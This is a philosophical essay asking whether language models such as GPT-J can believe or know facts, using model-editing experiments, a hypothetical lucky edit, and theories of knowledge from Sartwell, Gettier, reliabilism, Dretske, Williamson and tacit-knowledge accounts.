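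A model that recalls a fact in only one direction may still have stored a proposition, not just a one-way link between names. Calderon and colleagues found that the models they tested did worse on reverse questions when they had to generate the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from several options. This suggests that the difficulty is in retrieving the fact, at least in those models. GPT-J and other older models might have lacked the reverse fact altogether.

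The verdicts below assume that the model is otherwise the kind of system that can have beliefs.

| Case | Representationalism | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit suppresses the old fact | No, unless the old state still guides some answers | No for direct questions; in between if the model still relies on the fact elsewhere | No, unless the old belief predicts answers that the new one doesn't |
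| A probe finds the fact but the model never states it | Only if the state influences behaviour | Mostly no; in between if the model accepts the answer when offered it | No, unless the belief helps to predict other behaviour |
| The model recalls the fact only after reasoning | Yes if reasoning retrieves a stored fact; no if it infers a new one | Yes if the model reliably recalls it when it has time to reason | Yes for the model with reasoning, if the belief also predicts its other answers |
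| The model recalls the fact in one direction only | Yes if one state supports recall one way and recognition the other; doubtful if it only links one name to the next | In between, and closer to yes if the model recognises the reverse | Partly; the belief predicts one set of answers and mispredicts the other |

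## What turns a true stored belief into knowledge

Even if GPT-J believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Paris, it might not have known it. Someone who draws a horse's name from a hat and becomes convinced that the horse will win doesn't know that it will, even if it does. Most theories of knowledge require something more than true belief, usually to rule out luck.

An edit can make a network's stored answer true by luck. Suppose a language model has no settled answer about which city a minor composer came from. An engineer who has never heard of the composer picks Trieste at random from a list of twenty cities and installs it with a rank-one edit. Trieste happens to be right. Suppose this edit also works better than most, so the model gives the new answer however the question is worded and draws the obvious inferences from it. If the model has beliefs at all, it now has a true one about where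 the composer came from.

### True belief alone

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief. He excludes lucky guesses by denying that a guess is a belief, since a belief has to belong to a system of related beliefs. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned his view and four others into conditions on language models. They count a model as believing $p$, written $Bp$, if it assigns $p$ high confidence compared with the alternatives. Sartwell's stricter kind of belief, $B^+p$, requires three things:

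$$Bp, \qquad Bq \text{ for every } q \text{ that follows from } p, \qquad \text{no } q \text{ with } Bq \text{ that implies not-}p$$

The model knows $p$ if $B^+p$ holds and $p$ is true.

Neither a model nor a person can meet the second condition if it is taken literally, because every truth of logic follows from any proposition. A model that believed in this sense that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would have to believe every theorem of logic, including those nobody has proved.

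In practice, one can test only a sample of consequences. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict one another, so by the strict definition Llama did not know that platypuses are mammals. This seems harsh, because people say that mammals don't lay eggs in the same way that they say birds fly, without meaning that there are no exceptions. Llama did meet a looser definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, which requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right.

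Experiments on factual recall usually require much less. Fierro and colleagues point out that editing studies often count a fact as known if the model completes one sentence correctly, but judge an edit by whether it carries over to paraphrases.

Sartwell's answer to lucky guesses doesn't work for the lucky edit, because only the engineer is guessing. The edit leaves the model with a confident answer that fits its other answers, so anyone who thinks knowledge is merely true belief has to accept that the model knows where the composer came from.

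### Justification and Gettier's objection

On the traditional analysis, a true belief must also be justified to count as knowledge. For a language model, Fierro and colleagues require that people can at least partly interpret how it arrived at $p$. An experimenter might trace the answer to a training text that clearly states $p$, or check a chain of reasoning that leads to $p$. Fierro and colleagues use the second method to conclude that Llama knew that platypuses are mammals, because its step-by-step explanation was correct and mentioned that platypuses, unlike most mammals, lay eggs.

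The lucky edit fails the first test because no training text led to the answer, but it could easily appear to pass the second. After an edit, GPT-2 XL invented a medical career for Pierre Curie, and a model that answers "Trieste" could similarly describe a childhood near the harbour. An explanation can justify an answer only if the answer depends on it, so the experimenter would also have to show that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

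In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Fierro and colleagues retell an example of this kind, in which a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is out of his sight. His belief is justified and true, but it is true only by luck.

A model can end up in the same position without any editing. Suppose every text about the composer copies one encyclopedia entry, whose author confused him with a cousin of the same name who also came from Trieste. A model trained on these texts would give a true answer that came from a respectable source, but the source was right only by coincidence.

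The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that someone who knows has to reach the truth because of an intellectual virtue, such as care about evidence. She imagines a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts an innocent man because of fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the innocent man with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. The judge showed every virtue, but got the right result because of the swap rather than those virtues.

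Fierro and colleagues adapt this to models by requiring that whatever causes the belief be motivated only by truthfulness. The lucky edit clearly fails this condition. But a strict reading would also exclude everything a model learns by predicting text, because that training rewards likely words whether or not they are true. As a more practical test, Fierro and colleagues suggest using a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable training texts from unreliable ones.

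They also surveyed 105 volunteers, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The volunteers rated informal versions of the five definitions on a five-point scale, using the example of who wrote *Hamlet*. In the table, "agreed" means one of the top two ratings and "disagreed" means one of the bottom two.

| A model knows $p$ if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
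|---|---|---|
| $p$ is true and the model believes it in Sartwell's strict sense | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| $p$ is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| $p$ is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| $p$ is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
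| the model probably has true, strict beliefs in $p$ and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

When asked whether language models had knowledge at the time, 11 percent of the philosophers said yes and 54 percent said no. Among the computer scientists, 34 percent said yes and 31 percent said no. More people thought such models could have knowledge in theory, including 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists.

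The groups are small, and 11 percent of the philosophers is about six people. The survey also didn't explain the demanding condition about consequences, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the last definition misled some respondents. Still, the philosophers' favourite definition is one of the hardest to test on a network.

### Reliability and Mr Truetemp

Reliabilists, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, count a belief as justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can defend it. The engineer's method produces a true belief about one time in twenty, so on this view the model doesn't know the fact.

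Suppose a second engineer finds the composer's birthplace in a parish register and makes the same edit to another copy of the model. ROME's formula doesn't depend on why the engineer chose Trieste, so if both engineers use the same settings, the two edited models have identical weights. But a reliabilist would say that the second model knows where the composer was born and the first doesn't. No probe or tracing experiment could find this difference, because the models differ only in how they got their weights.

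Reliabilists also have to decide which process to assess. The edited model may recall Trieste through the same layers it uses for thousands of facts learned from text. If recall through those layers is right nine times out of ten, the lucky belief looks like the product of a reliable process, unless we count the engineer's guess as part of that process. Counting it seems right, since people don't come to know something they made up just by remembering it accurately.

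The best-known objection to reliabilism is Keith Lehrer's 1990 story of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He has no idea why he has these beliefs and never checks them against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that although the beliefs come from a highly reliable process, Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no reason to trust them.

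Truetemp and the edited model both have true beliefs because someone altered them internally. But Truetemp's device keeps measuring, so his belief would change if the temperature did. The engineer would have installed Trieste as the composer's birthplace even if he had been born in Venice. So a reliabilist can say that Truetemp knows and the edited model doesn't, while Lehrer would say that neither knows.

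An answer learned from many texts has a better claim to be knowledge than the lucky edit because it depends on the fact. If the composer had come from Venice, most of the people who wrote about him would have said so, and the model would have learned to answer "Venice". But like Truetemp, a model such as GPT-J can't check whether the source of its answer is reliable, and it keeps no record of which texts the answer came from. Its answers also don't update as Truetemp's beliefs do when the temperature changes, because its weights stay fixed after training. If the answer to a question changes, as it can when the question is about who holds an office, the model will keep giving the old one.

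Some newer models may have part of what Truetemp lacks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a review of research on the insides of these models, cites work that found features for how confident a model is in its knowledge of a person or thing. If such a feature is accurate, and the model relies on it when deciding whether to answer, the model has some sensitivity to its own reliability. An experimenter could make a lucky edit and test whether the feature responds to the new answer as it does to a learned one.

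The number of texts matters only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the composer came from either Trieste or Venice, with even odds, and each text has a 90 percent chance of being right. If three independent texts all say Trieste, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.1^3} \approx 0.999$$

If one source makes a claim 90% likely to be true, two more sources that copied it leave the probability at 90%. Training doesn't distinguish copies from independent sources. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored more about invented people when the same facts appeared more often in training, although the repetitions weren't evidence that the facts were true. A popular mistake can therefore become as firmly fixed in the weights as a well-documented truth.

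### Information

The philosopher Fred Dretske replaced justification with information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities, and $k$ alone would leave the probability below one. Someone knows that $s$ is $F$ if this information causes or sustains their belief that $s$ is $F$. On this account, Truetemp knows the temperature as long as his device can't go wrong under normal conditions.

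The lucky edit gives the weights information about which city the engineer picked, but none about where the composer came from. If the twenty cities were equally likely before the edit, the probability that the composer came from Trieste was one in twenty, and learning that the edited model answers "Trieste" does not change that probability.

Storing a choice among twenty cities takes about 4.3 bits, and the edit stores them whether or not the city is right. When researchers measure how many bits of knowledge a network holds per weight, they are measuring storage in this sense. Allen-Zhu and Li could make such measurements using invented people, even though there were no facts about those people for the network to carry information about.

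Dretske's condition seems too strict for anything learned from text. Even three independent sources left the probability slightly below one, so the model would not know where the composer came from, and neither would a person who had read the same sources. Dretske avoids this by ignoring possibilities that are irrelevant in the circumstances. But then someone has to decide whether an error in a biography is relevant, and the formula doesn't determine that.

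### Knowledge without a recipe

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson holds that knowing is a basic state of mind that someone can be in only if what they know is true. He denies that knowledge can be analysed as true belief plus further conditions, and thinks philosophers do better to explain belief in terms of knowledge. On his view, to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it.

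Williamson can still address luck, because he also thinks that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. The engineer could easily have picked Venice, so the edited model doesn't know. But if networks have states of mind at all, his view makes the two identical models even stranger. The model whose engineer used the register would be in a different state of mind from its twin, although all their weights and activations were the same. On his view, a researcher who looked for a belief in the weights and then searched the network for whatever made it knowledge would be looking for something that doesn't exist.

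The "knowledge bank" definition is Fierro and colleagues' version of Williamson's view. They suggest that a knowledge bank could be anything from whatever a model outputs to a separate component that stores what the model knows, and they note that nobody has identified such a component in a language model. Their formal version doesn't require the bank's contents to be true, so by that definition the edited GPT-J could know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which Williamson would reject. The 84 percent of philosophers who disagreed with the definition may not have been disagreeing with Williamson.

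### Tacit knowledge

Speakers of English follow grammatical rules that most of them could not state. Noam Chomsky explained this by saying that they know the rules tacitly. W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit the same sentences, and asked what could make it true that a speaker follows one set and not another.

The philosopher Martin Davies argued in 1990 that whether someone has tacit knowledge of a rule depends on how their answers come about. They have it if their answers in the cases the rule covers share an internal cause, which Davies calls a causal common factor. This requires more than behaving as if one followed the rule, but the rule doesn't have to be written down anywhere. For example, a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, even though only one of these rules describes what happens inside it.

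Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this idea to facts. She imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network meets Davies's main condition if one internal process produces "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another produces "Berlin" for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers without meeting the condition. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by altering the process behind one answer about the tower. In the first network, every answer about the tower changes, while in the second only that answer does.

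Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with the same meaning share some property that engages the common factor. He thought that networks with distributed representations fail the last condition, because their activation patterns vary with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two may not share such a property.

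Budding thinks it is enough for similar inputs to produce vectors that are close together. She attributes this closeness to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into their starting vectors. But a token's starting vector is the same in every text, so much of the closeness between different wordings must arise in later layers, where her weaker condition could still hold.

Budding's main evidence is Meng and colleagues' edits. If a feed-forward layer contains a common factor for the tower's location, changing it should change the answers to paraphrased questions and leave other facts alone, and Meng and colleagues largely found this. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and points out that edits sometimes miss paraphrases or affect unrelated facts, perhaps because facts share units. She also accepts, citing Hase and colleagues, that causal tracing may not locate the common factor, which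 could extend over several layers.

The evidence is weaker than she suggests, for two reasons. First, a ROME edit acts at the subject's name, so its success with paraphrases that keep the name shows only that they all pass through the same point, as does every other question about the tower. Second, Davies requires inputs with the same meaning to share a cause, but the edit about toothache did not carry over to "odontalgia".

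The second problem is that an edit can create the common cause it appears to reveal. Makelov and colleagues found that edits can work by opening a pathway that the network hadn't been using. Subtracting the edit removes all of the edited model's "Rome" answers, so the edit is good evidence that those answers have a common cause. It is much weaker evidence about what produced "Paris" before the edit.

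Other research suggests that a fact may not have its own common factor. Beckmann and Queloz describe two pathways that the language model Claude 3.5 uses to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of several sports, including football. The other responds to "Michael Jordan", raises the score of basketball and lowers those of the alternatives. The model's answer comes from adding these effects together. Each pathway is a common cause of some family of answers, but the first pathway's family is much wider than the fact about Jordan.

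Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. Critics object that it doesn't have to involve concepts; for example, a speaker can follow a rule about verbs without having the concept of a verb. They also object that people can use a belief for almost any purpose, while tacit knowledge of grammar helps with little besides producing and understanding sentences. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview with her university's news site, Cursor, Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

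Knowledge of facts raises a further difficulty that knowledge of grammar doesn't. The rules that guide a speaker's sentences partly determine what that speaker's language is, so they can hardly be false. But nothing inside a network affects where the Eiffel Tower is. The lucky edit meets Davies's conditions as well as any other successful edit, and so does the false edit that makes the network place the tower in Rome. Davies's account describes how a network organises its answers, but knowledge also requires something that connects those answers to the truth.

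### Knowing and understanding

Someone can know that the sky is blue without understanding why. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. At the first, a model connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second, it connects a thing to facts about it, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. At the third, it connects many facts through a principle.

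The second level is close to what people usually mean by knowing a fact. Beckmann and Queloz describe it as depending on connections that exist in the real world. A feed-forward layer could falsely link the bridge to Chicago by the same mechanism, so the mechanism alone can't show that a model understands the state of the world; the links must also be true.

Their main example of the third level is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock, so $55 + 71 = 126$ becomes 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100 percent. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. Its score for a possible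 answer $c$ to $a + b$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

summed over five values of $k$. Every term is 1 for the correct answer. With $k = 1$ alone, the neighbouring answer 14 would score 0.998, which is almost as high as 13. With $k = 20$, it would score only 0.44, but some answers further away would score nearly 1. Adding several values of $k$ leaves only the correct answer with a high score throughout.

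With this change, the network went from having a list of correct answers to having a method that also worked for sums it had never seen. We can reasonably call this understanding if understanding means being able to apply a principle. That is less convincing if understanding why something is true also involves being able to explain it, as the philosopher Alison Hills thinks, because this network can only output numbers.

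Luck also matters less here. Suppose an engineer filled in the weights at random and happened to produce the same method as the trained network's. The network would then work out all 12,769 possible sums correctly, as reliably as the trained network does. The lucky edit gives one correct answer and no way of getting others. At least for a reliabilist, then, a network that gets a reliable method by luck can still know the answers the method produces, whereas a network that gets only a single answer by luck doesn't know that answer.

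Language models often use several mechanisms in parallel for a single task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines one mechanism that estimates the sum at around 92 with others that work out its final digits. Beckmann and Queloz think this reliance on many mechanisms makes the models' understanding unlike that of humans, who tend to look for a few simple principles. They don't think it rules out understanding, since people need simple principles partly because their working memory is limited.

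### Who knows

If a language model does know where the composer came from, it is unclear exactly what has the knowledge. The weights are the obvious candidate because they persist between conversations, but it would be more accurate to say that the system running the weights has the knowledge, and that the weights store what it needs. A file of weights can't answer anything unless a computer is running it. Similarly, people say that a person, rather than the person's synapses, knows where Paris is, though the synapses help to explain how.

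A single conversation can contain knowledge that the weights don't, and it can turn a lucky answer into knowledge. Suppose the edited model uses a search tool to find a scan of the parish register, which confirms that the composer came from Trieste. In that conversation, the answer rests on good evidence. The weights haven't changed, so the next conversation will start with the lucky answer again.

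The third candidate is the character the model plays. A user can ask a model to speak as a schoolteacher in 1850, who can't know about the Eiffel Tower because nobody has built it yet. If the model plays the part well, a question about the tower will baffle the teacher, even though the weights store the answer. Conversely, a model playing a brilliant surgeon may describe an operation completely wrong, even though the surgeon in the story knows how to do it.

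What a character knows is therefore mostly a matter of fiction. The helpful assistant that companies train their models to play is a difficult case, because its answers are supposed to be true in the real world. When the assistant answers "Trieste", it seems harmless to say that it knows this if the system running it does. But a refusal given in character is poor evidence that the system lacks the knowledge, just as an actor's lines are poor evidence of what the actor knows.

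### The library

All of this may be too generous to language models. A visitor to a library can learn where a composer came from by reading a biography, but nobody thinks that the library already knew it. If a language model is like a library with a very good search system, its users may gain knowledge from it even though it knows nothing.

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson defend this kind of denial. They were replying to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", shown by their success at tasks, and possibly some of the worldly knowledge that people have. One of their objections is that Yildirim and Paul treat language models as agents rather than as models. By comparison, a weather model can represent a storm accurately, but it is meteorologists who know the storm is coming.

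Comparing a language model to a library is fair to Dretske's account, which requires belief as well as information for knowledge. A library knows nothing, however much information it carries, because it has no beliefs. The same is true of a language model if it has nothing that deserves to be called a belief.

If knowledge belongs to agents who can look for evidence and correct their mistakes, then GPT-J, which can do neither, has a weak claim to it, even if some of its states are very like beliefs. A system that can search for sources, compare them with its first answer and revise that answer has a stronger claim.

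Even someone who denies that language models know anything needs to distinguish the lucky edit from an answer learned from good sources. A thermometer doesn't know the temperature, but people can learn the temperature from it, unless it is stuck at 20 degrees and just happens to be right. Similarly, a user who asks the luckily edited model about the composer gets a true answer but still doesn't know where he came from.
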